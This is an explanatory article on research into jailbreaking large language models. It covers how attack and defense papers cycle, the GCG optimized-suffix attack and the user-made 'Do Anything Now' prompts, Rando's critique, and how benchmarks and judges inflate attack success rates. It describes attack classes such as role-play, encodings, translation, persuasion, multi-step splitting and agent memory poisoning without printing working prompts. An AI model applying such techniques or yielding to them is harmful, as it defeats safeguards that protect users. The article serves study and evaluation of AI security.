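# How the publication cycle of LLM jailbreak attacks and defenses shapes what is known

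## What jailbreaks are and how papers about them are published

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, which their developers train to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Since 2023, researchers have published papers about jailbreaks in a recurring pattern, in which some propose attacks, others propose defenses, and later papers show that the defenses fail.

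### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called "pretraining", and picks up a good deal of dangerous information along with language. Developers train it to follow instructions and decline some kinds of request only after pretraining. In a common method, people compare candidate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Some developers have another AI system do part of the comparing.

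Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably remove its dangerous knowledge. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a leading machine learning conference, describes refusal as a security feature on top of a model that still has hazardous knowledge and can use it. Developers may also filter what goes into the model and what comes out. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes this layered approach in its account of the International AI Safety Report. A jailbreak may therefore have to get past the model's training, the filters, or both.

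In the working definition from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt, P′, to try to get an on-topic answer to a request, P, for something the model's developer trained it to avoid. The paper's mildest sample request is for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The attack fails if the model refuses P′ and succeeds if it gives an on-topic answer to P. Any other reply, such as one about bath bombs to a question about bombs, counts as unclear. Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for quality, so a useless but on-topic answer counted as a success.

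### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. Prompt injection is an attack on the user by an outsider, who plants text in a web page, email or document. A model that reads the text while working for the user then acts against the user's wishes, perhaps by sending private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction. Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and data through one channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

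People use the term "prompt injection" loosely. The programmer Simon Willison complained about people who say it when they mean jailbreaking, and wrote a post on the difference (Willison, 2024). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term more broadly, to cover both "direct" prompt injection, which comes from the user, and "indirect" prompt injection, which involves planted text. The narrow sense, which covers only planted text, makes clear who is attacking whom.

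Many studies test both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, tested twelve defenses, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop injections, and used the same families of attack against all of them. They regard both as cases of an older problem, finding inputs that make a machine learning system misbehave. The harms differ, though, and a success rate for one is weak evidence about the other.

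### The vocabulary of an attack paper

An attack is a method for producing jailbreaks or prompt injections, or a single input that works as one. A defense is any training method, filter, instruction or system design meant to stop attacks. The target model is the model researchers try the attack on.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see, what they can change and how much computing power they can use. The attacker in Wei and colleagues' study could type into a chat window and adjust each attempt based on earlier replies. They could not inspect the model or its training data, rewrite the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") or edit the conversation history.

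The most important assumption is how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and can compute how a small change to the input would change the output. For example, a student could download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the weights, ask it the stop-sign question and calculate which word did most to trigger the refusal. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The student could put the same question to a public chatbot in three wordings and note which ones it declines. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a middle case, in which the service also returns the probability of each possible next word. The student could then see how close the chatbot had come to answering.

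### From forum posts to an automated attack

Ordinary users wrote the first jailbreaks. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, nearly four in five did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts reached an attack success rate (the share of test requests on which an attack works) of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

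In July 2023, Wei and colleagues posted a paper asking why jailbreaks still worked after so much safety training. They proposed two explanations. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks innocent. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse it.

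To test the idea, they built attacks from each explanation and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing, and 317 more that they did not look at until they had collected their data. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' tests, which past safety work had targeted.

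Success alone does not show that the explanations are right, since an attack can work for reasons its inventor never thought of. The researchers tested competing objectives more directly by replacing the key instruction in one attack with a neutral one and reversing the instructions in another. In both cases, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. The evidence for mismatched generalization is less direct, because the researchers could not see the companies' training data and had to infer what was missing from it.

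*Jailbroken* also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because scale does not resolve a conflict between training goals and may widen the gap between what a model can understand and what its safety training covers. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described these two factors only as "a prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the second factor again by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

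Later the same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that generates jailbreaks automatically. It uses white-box access to search for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request. The strings often look like gibberish. One string, found using 25 harmful requests, also worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna, a small open model; the equivalent figure for Meta's Llama 2 was 84%.

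Surprisingly, strings that the researchers had tuned only on small open models also worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. They tried 388 requests and counted a success if any of four strings worked. The success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% for Claude 1, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Without any string, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and the other three models with none.

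These counts are generous. A single string tuned on two families of open models succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4, and the PaLM 2 figure allowed eight tries at each answer. The attacks also transferred very unevenly. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models fared badly partly because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make it an unusually good stand-in. Even so, the result changed what a threat model could reasonably assume. As NIST points out, anyone can use an open-weight model to develop attacks on a closed one.

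GCG then became a standard test. It was automatic, its code was public, and it came with AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings, so a team with a new defense could run it and report a number. According to the ICLR Blogposts essay, the field still measures robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers usually run GCG without adapting it to the defense they are testing.

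### Preprints, workshops and main conferences

Most of these papers first appear as preprints, which are manuscripts that researchers post on a public server, usually arXiv, before peer review. Posting takes days at most, and other researchers, journalists and companies start reading right away.

In machine learning, the main conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences. Anonymous experts review each paper, and acceptance counts as formal publication. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set a submission deadline of May 6 and a decision date of September 24, four and a half months later. NeurIPS scheduled the main sessions to begin on December 8, seven months after the deadline. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track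 that year received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or about one in four. Authors whose papers are rejected can revise them and try the next conference, which adds months. Some instead submit to journals, which take papers all year.

A workshop is a smaller meeting on a narrow subject, attached to a main conference but with its own organizers and usually its own call for papers. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for this year. Workshops review papers faster than the main conference does. NeurIPS suggested August 29 as the submission date for workshop papers and required decisions by September 29. Many workshops are "non-archival", which means that a paper accepted there does not count as formally published and can still be published elsewhere. AI-Native Academia, one of the 2026 workshops, offers non-archival tracks of four and nine pages. In 2024 the NeuroAI Workshop even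 invited short versions of papers that were still under review at the main conference. The same work can thus appear as a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper within a single year.

### The cycle, step by step

Conference calendars set some of the intervals in the publication cycle, and cases with known dates give a rough idea of the others. The GCG attack is a useful example because several of the same people were involved at different points in the cycle.

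The cycle begins with a preprint describing an attack. Its authors may work at universities, nonprofits or AI companies. The GCG team came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI. They released their paper on July 27, 2023, and had told the companies earlier that week, as Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times*.

After a paper goes online, its reviewed version appears in about a month at a workshop or in four to seven months at a main conference. *Jailbroken* went online in July 2023, and Wei and colleagues gave a talk on it at NeurIPS that December.

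Companies often patch a jailbreak before the paper describing it appears at a conference, so the paper's success rates may describe a model that its developer has already changed. When Willison tried one of the published GCG strings on ChatGPT, it worked. By the following week, WIRED reported, each company had blocked the exploits in the GCG paper, but none had found a way to block such attacks in general, and co-author Zico Kolter gave the magazine new strings that worked. Patches against whole collections of jailbreaks can take much longer. Shen and colleagues found that the November 6, 2023 version of ChatGPT held the success rate below 10% for about 71% of the user-made prompts they tested, nearly a year after the first of those prompts appeared. That patch could also be evaded, since changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%.

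Academic groups and the companies themselves publish defense papers, from a few months to a year or more after the attacks they address. Circuit Breakers, one of the better-known defense papers, describes training a model on examples of attacks so that it will resist new ones. It appeared in June 2024, eleven months after GCG, and Andy Zou, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson helped write both papers.

Then somebody breaks the defense, which means showing that it fails where its authors reported that it held. Usually other researchers do this, and they may design an attack specifically against that defense. A break can come quickly. Schwinn and Geisler reported one for Circuit Breakers in July 2024, about a month after its release. Nasr and colleagues included Circuit Breakers among the twelve defenses they tested in October 2025, and found none of them robust. At least one of the twelve had appeared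 earlier that year. Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, the first two names on the October 2025 paper, had also co-authored GCG.

A paper that breaks a defense is itself an attack paper, so it can start the next round, but new attacks also appear without one. GCG set off what Zou and colleagues later called "a gold rush" of research on both jailbreaks and defenses. A variation on a known attack may take only days to produce, as Kolter's new strings showed, while a new class of attack can take months.

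## Why researchers keep publishing new attacks

Researchers have good professional reasons to write attack papers. A new attack can take little work to produce, its result can be reported as a single percentage, and its target may be a product that readers already use. These papers became so common that in 2025 Javier Rando, then at ETH Zurich, published an essay, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, asking colleagues to stop writing most of them.

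### How many attack papers there are

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of jailbreak papers, but the wider field of AI safety has grown quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three of the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. The number on AI safety rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, while the conferences' total output nearly doubled. ICLR and ICML alone accepted another 999 in 2026. Over the whole period, 286 papers dealt mainly with red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, and 199 with safeguards. The figures leave out preprints and workshop papers, so they miss much of the jailbreak literature.

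*Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Singh and Gupta, 2026) searched two large databases of academic publications for work on jailbreaks, prompt injection and several privacy attacks. It found 410 papers from 2022 onward, and the average paper was about four months old. Most of their 1,493 authors had written just one or two of the papers. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) was cited most, 313 times.

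The most recent count of attacks comes from a "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 271 candidate studies or methods on attack and 88 on defense. Removing duplicates and work outside their scope left 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defenses. This screening reduced the ratio of attacks to defenses from about three to one to less than two to one, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as a separate attack.

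In some areas, attacks do not outnumber defenses. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a review of attacks on robots and other machines that large AI models control, lists 58 attacks and 61 defenses. Surveys of LLM security also differ in the ratio of attack papers to defense papers they cite. Youqian Zhang (2026) compared four of them in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* and found that one cites five attack papers for every defense paper, while another cites more defense papers than attack papers.

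### What makes an attack paper attractive

The simplest attacks need little more than an idea and a chatbot account. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into runnable code, describes them as often being "lightweight prompt or program variants". Others take more work, and Mia and colleagues list heavy use of queries or computing power as a common limitation of attacks that refine their prompts automatically.

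AI has begun to do some of the work of developing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers used AI agents to improve on more than 30 existing attacks. The agents produced stronger attacks, mostly by recombining known methods.

Defenses usually take more resources than attacks, because a defense has to work inside a product without making it slow or unhelpful. Zhang argues that showing a system can fail is often an academic problem, while making it robust can become an industrial one. In an example from outside LLMs, Zhang notes that researchers can extract a neural network by measuring the hardware it runs on with fairly accessible laboratory equipment, but stopping them may require redesigning the hardware.

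Progress on attacks is also easy to measure. A researcher can run a new attack and the best earlier one on the same model, using a public set of harmful requests, and report the higher success rate. Defenses can't be judged by that rate alone, because a defense that refuses everything would score perfectly. An attack paper also needs to show only that some model failed under some conditions, whereas readers take a defense paper to claim that its method will hold against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang calls the first claim "existential" and the second "universal", and thinks this difference makes attacks easier to publish.

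Zhang points out that each new model or interface gives researchers another target, and the best-known models seem to attract the most attention. Shen and colleagues found that about 93% of jailbreaks on FlowGPT, a website where users share prompts, were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Those jailbreaks came from hobbyists, so the figure is only indirect evidence about academics, who also have practical reasons to test small open models that they can run themselves.

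Press interest probably also encourages researchers to publish attacks. *The New York Times* and WIRED both covered GCG, and a failure in ChatGPT is easier to turn into a headline than one in a model few people have heard of. This is an inference, though, as no study seems to have tested whether the hope of coverage affects what researchers choose to work on.

The evidence that reviewers favor attacks is mixed. Zhang argues that one new failure is often enough to count as a novel contribution, while a defense that survives a determined attacker is much harder to produce. Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy. Of these, security venues had published 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers, while AI venues had published 332 and 297. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defense papers than attack papers, so the counts give no sign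 that reviewers at those three conferences prefer attacks.

The counts of attack and defense papers could not settle the matter either, because they cover only papers that other researchers chose to cite and leave out those that reviewers rejected. They also depend heavily on which reviews are used. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while one on provable robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. And companies often keep their defenses private, as Zhang acknowledges, which makes defensive work look scarcer than it is.

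A field may also need many attack papers at first, because nobody can defend a system without knowing how it fails. Zhang agrees that this is true of young fields but doubts that it explains the whole imbalance, since the gap between attack and defense papers widened from 2017 to 2022 as AI security matured. But that period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, when researchers had barely begun to study jailbreaks, so the trend is weak evidence about jailbreak research.

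### Rando's argument against most jailbreak papers

Rando does not object to the early papers, because the first jailbreaks showed that changing the input could get past a model's refusals. Rando also praises GCG and methods that use one LLM to jailbreak another, because they introduced new ways to attack models at scale.

Rando thinks jailbreak research has since become a contest for slightly higher attack success rates, much like the one around ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that research teams competed for years to classify with fewer errors. The comparison is a little unfair to ImageNet, where better scores meant that computers had become better at recognizing images. Researchers may learn nothing from a higher attack success rate against a model that everyone knows is vulnerable.

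Rando therefore asks researchers to decide, before they start, whether they expect to find a new vulnerability (a weakness in the system) or only a better exploit (a way of using a known weakness). A typical exploit paper slightly changes a method that already worked on a model and reports a gain of 5%. The example that comes up most often is a new fictional setting for a role-play jailbreak.

Buffer overflows in older software are a precedent. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess can sometimes take over the program. After a well-known article, *Smashing The Stack for Fun and Profit*, explained the technique, security researchers did not write hundreds of papers that each presented another overflow, according to Rando. The contributions that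 mattered were defenses, such as randomizing the memory layout so that attackers cannot predict it, and fundamentally different exploits, such as "return-into-libc", which makes a program misuse code it has already loaded.

The last example, return-into-libc, complicates the distinction. It exploits the same kind of memory error as earlier attacks, yet Rando counts it as important. It mattered because it bypassed defenses that only stopped attackers from running their own code. In practice, then, Rando's criterion includes exploits of known vulnerabilities that change what a defender has to do and excludes those that only raise a score.

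The essay proposes three tests for a jailbreak paper at a main conference:

- The paper should find a vulnerability in a model or defense whose makers say it is robust, using requests that the developer's policy actually forbids. A systematic way past Circuit Breakers, the 2024 training method, would qualify. Success against a model that nobody trained to resist may not carry over to one that somebody did.
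- It should not repeat a known vulnerability. Researchers already know that role-play and encodings work, so another story or another code adds little. Rando also sees little value in showing that a small change to an attack gets past a patch, since patches do not fix the underlying problem.
- It can explore a new threat model as products change, for example in models that take images as well as text, or in agents that act on a user's behalf.

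The rule about patches seems too strict. Outsiders need a way to check whether a developer has fixed a problem or only blocked one wording of it. Shen and colleagues got past OpenAI's patch by rewording old prompts, which showed how little the patch had changed, even though they found no new vulnerability.

Rando later added several objections from colleagues to the essay. One was that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando called this a great point and suggested talking to outside reviewers and colleagues while a project is still an idea, but maintained that essays like this one help people reflect.

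Another objection was that incremental papers bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but would rather have newcomers work on problems where they could make more difference. *Claudini* provides some evidence for the objection. Agents that began with the whole library of earlier attacks did far better than agents that began with GCG alone, so the small improvements had accumulated into something useful for building stronger attacks. However, a stronger attack does not necessarily explain why models fail.

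Some colleagues also said that models were getting safer. Rando agreed that systems had become more robust in practice, but attributed most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which are harder to attack from outside. These products protect users from present risks, but they also make it harder for researchers to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem, and every system so far had been broken in some way. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expands on this reply, arguing that a decade of research made slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as making image classifiers withstand tiny changes to a picture, and that the move to language models has made matters worse.

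### Which attacks revealed a new weakness

Applied to the main classes of attack, the distinction mostly separates the first examples of each class from their successors.

Role-play prompts ask a model to answer as a character who has no rules. The first ones showed that users could talk a model out of refusing. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks they had collected into groups with similar wording, and the earliest and most widespread of the large groups consisted of role-play prompts. Later prompts changed the character or the story, often adding other tricks, but most exploited the same weakness.

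Disguised requests, such as encoded ones, revealed the gap in safety training that Wei and colleagues called "mismatched generalization". Attacks that hide a request in computer code or in a picture made of typed characters are mostly variations on the same idea, though each may show developers another gap to close.

Automatically optimized strings such as GCG's were new in 2023 because no person had to write them and they transferred from open models to closed ones. *Claudini* counts more than 30 descendants of GCG, which have mainly improved the search for such strings.

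Attacks in which one LLM writes jailbreaks for another are a borderline case. They usually find the kinds of prompts a person might write, so by the strict test they exploit old weaknesses. Rando still counts the first of these attacks as an advance because they automated the work. There is less reason to count later versions that organize the search differently as advances.

Some attacks spread a harmful aim over several messages or steps, each of which looks harmless. Mia and colleagues describe versions that split up a request and others that weaken a model's refusal through a long stretch of harmless reasoning. Early attacks of this kind arguably taught researchers something new by showing that a safeguard can classify every message correctly and still miss the harmful aim of the whole sequence.

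Among recent attacks, those on agents have the best claim to being new. For instance, an agent may keep a memory between sessions, so that text planted in one session affects what it does in another. A chatbot with no memory cannot fail this way. Mia and colleagues also found in their own tests that an agent's plans, memory and use of tools could be unsafe even when a filter had made its final answer safe. They caution that evidence on memory attacks is still limited.

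Other researchers might group some of these attacks differently, but the 116 attacks reviewed by Mia and colleagues almost certainly exploit far fewer than 116 weaknesses.

### Rewards outside academia

Hobbyists have less need than researchers to be original. On JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks from early 2023, users voted for prompts that worked and against those that did not. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. A prompt that copied an old idea well could therefore rank first, but a paper that did the same would have a poor chance of getting into a conference.

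The best record of this early period is JailbreakHub, Shen and colleagues' collection of jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first year. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. The most active account in the collection refined and posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, targeting GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

Popular jailbreak prompts inspired variants. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the larger groups. The researchers suggest that people shared the prompts that worked and forgot the rest, although the study did not test every small group in as much detail as the large ones.

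Some hobbyists also wanted secrecy. Shen and colleagues found users asking others not to post one group of prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later, but this group took 109 days to get from Discord to those websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Hobbyists have a reason to keep a working jailbreak private because publicity makes a patch more likely, whereas academics get credit only by publishing.

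Jailbreaks kept spreading despite this secrecy. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of the new jailbreaks in the collection came from websites, and some users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer it to others as a service.

Companies also offer money for attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public contest to jailbreak models that can process images, with $60,000 in prizes. Entrants made 41,233 submissions, of which 14,448 were confirmed jailbreaks. The prizes averaged about $4 per confirmed jailbreak, so most entrants probably had other reasons to take part, such as the challenge or a place in the rankings. Some developers also pay for reports of flaws through bug bounties.

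Firms that sell security testing also benefit from new attacks, because a long list of flaws helps persuade customers that they need testing. The *Language Model Security Database*, kept by Promptfoo, a company that sells testing tools, listed 985 findings as of September 9, 2026. The database covers more than jailbreaks and draws on academic preprints. A variation that Rando would advise against publishing can still be useful to a vendor, because customers may want to know whether it works on their systems.

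## How attack success is measured and why the figures disagree

To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), researchers take a list of harmful requests and try the attack on each one up to K times. A judge, which may be a word list, a model or a person, labels each response a success or a failure. A request counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one of its K responses. For n requests, let sᵢ equal 1 if request i succeeded in this sense and 0 if it did not. Then

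ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Two papers can apply this formula correctly and still measure different things, because the result depends on K and the judge as well as the attack.

### How extra attempts raise the rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

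1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts. Repeating the attack, without improving it, raises the chance of at least one success. With 90 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^90, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 400 attempts, it is 98%.

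The formula applies to a single request, and real lists mix easy requests with hard ones. If half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed, the average is still 1%, but 90 attempts at each give an ASR of about 42%, not the 60% the formula gives for that average. A reader can't convert a published one-attempt rate into a 90-attempt rate without the results for each request. The formula also doesn't fit attacks that use earlier failures to adjust later attempts, because those attempts are not independent.

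### Three kinds of judge

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the model's response for phrases that models use when they refuse, and to count the attack as a success if none appear. Zou and colleagues used a version of this method for GCG. It is fast and free, but it counts gibberish and off-topic answers as successes. It can also miss a success when the model apologizes and then helps anyway.

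Response length also affects keyword matching. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing the maximum length of the target model's response could change the ASR by up to 30%. This is probably because a longer response has more room for one of the listed phrases. Earlier papers used different limits.

A trained classifier is a model tuned on examples of good and bad responses. It gives the same result each time and costs little to run, but it can fail on text unlike its training examples. The third kind of judge is a general language model with a rubric, or written grading instructions. A rubric can cover whether a response is useful as well as whether the target model refused.

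*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges on 300 prompts and responses, including 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labeled the responses and agreed about 95% of the time, and their majority label served as the correct answer. A false positive is a harmless response that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

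| Judge | Kind | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Keyword matching | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Trained classifier | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | Model with instructions | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Model with instructions | 11.6% | 5.5% |

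Keyword matching also ranks attacks badly. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to grade 1,361 responses, then rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. Keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 higher than the human graders did, on average. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who trusted it would have tended to prefer the less effective attacks. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, and −1 would mean the reverse order.

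Language models with rubrics did best in these comparisons, but their accuracy may not carry over to the new attacks and models that jailbreak papers study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on attacks and target models that differed from the ones used to validate them, and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that LLM judges' resistance to manipulation also depends heavily on the wording of the instructions and on which model does the judging.

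A judge's small error rate can also add up over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses. If it scores 50 responses to each request and its errors are independent, it will report a success on about 39.5% of requests even if the attack never works. A judge that looks accurate on single responses may therefore be unfit for a test that counts a request as a success if any of its many responses is accepted.

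### An invented pair of papers

Suppose two teams test the same attack on the same model with the same 100 requests. On each attempt, the model has an 85% chance of refusing, a 5% chance of giving a useful answer, and a 10% chance of producing off-topic text that contains no refusal. The first team makes one attempt per request and counts only useful answers as successes, so it reports an attack success rate of about 5%.

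The second team makes ten attempts and matches keywords. Its judge accepts the off-topic text too, so each attempt succeeds with probability 15%, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The second paper could claim to beat the first by 75 percentage points, though the two attacks are identical. The expected rates for all four combinations show where the gain comes from:

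| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 5% | 40% |
| Keyword matching | 15% | 80% |

Both judges work as intended, so mistaken verdicts don't explain the gap. The second team could have found the problem by running the first team's attack ten times and scoring the results with its own judge.

### Four benchmarks

AdvBench, the benchmark released with the GCG attack, gave researchers a common list of requests for comparing results, and a strict measure of success alongside the loose one. The strict measure required the model to reproduce a harmful string exactly, while the loose one only required it to go along with an instruction. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 88 of 100 strings and 99 of 100 instructions.

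AdvBench's flaws became clear once it was widely used. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts that ask for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that happens to do well on that subject gets credit many times over. Other prompts are badly worded, and many ask for information that is easy to find. One of the HarmBench researchers spent ten minutes searching the web for each of 20 random AdvBench requests and found answers to half of them.

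Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in February 2024 to make results comparable across papers. They had found at least nine different test setups in earlier work, with little overlap in the attacks each paper compared. They wrote 510 harmful behaviors, including some that depend on a supplied document or image, fixed the length of the responses and trained a classifier to judge them. They also set aside 100 behaviors for development and barred researchers from tuning attacks or defenses on the rest. In their comparison of 18 attacks and 33 models, every attack did badly against at least one model and every model was weak against at least one attack.

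StrongREJECT appeared the same month and addressed a different problem. Many reported successes were useless to an attacker. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they got mostly empty or incoherent answers. Their benchmark has 313 prompts that major models refuse and that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. A refusal scores 0. For other responses, the judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1 and averages the two. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75.

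HarmBench and StrongREJECT define success differently. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model tries to write malicious software, even if the code doesn't run, because the benchmark is meant to separate a model's safeguards from its skill. StrongREJECT gives an attack little credit if the model's answer wouldn't help anyone. HarmBench's definition suits a developer checking whether a refusal held, while StrongREJECT's suits someone estimating the danger to the public.

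JailbreakBench followed within a few months and aimed to make results reproducible. Many researchers had kept their prompts private or tested commercial models that later changed. Chao and colleagues built a public archive of prompts and responses, a leaderboard, and a list of 100 harmful behaviors, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to catch defenses that refuse too much. They chose Llama 3 70B as the judge because anyone can keep a copy, and they barred attackers from using it while developing their attacks.

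In this setting, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 84% in the original paper, and on 4% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 46.9%. Chao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, although they also used the attack somewhat differently and tested a later version of GPT-4.

Newer benchmarks have not replaced older ones. For example, *Jailbreak Foundry*, which reran 30 published attacks under one fixed judge, still uses AdvBench despite its flaws.

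### Eight attacks, three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far these choices can change a result. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid duplicates. Their three judges were keyword matching, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rubric, which counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Combining the three models gives 150 cases for each attack:

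| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (layered fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
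| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first under keyword matching and last under the rubric. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it. These responses contain neither a refusal nor any help, which supports the rubric's low score and fits what Souly and colleagues had seen with Scots Gaelic two years earlier.

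The classifier's results are harder to interpret. It was more lenient than the rubric on translation and PAIR but rejected every DeepInception response, perhaps because it handles stories badly. It was also given only the one response that a separate scoring program had picked, whereas keyword matching could accept any of the responses. The differences between columns therefore reflect the whole procedure, not just the choice of judge.

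A second experiment on Vicuna changed the number of attempts. In the main test, the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64% under the rubric, while DeepInception made one attempt and scored 32%. When the researchers cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five attempts, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. With only one search, rewriting also had fewer starting points, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

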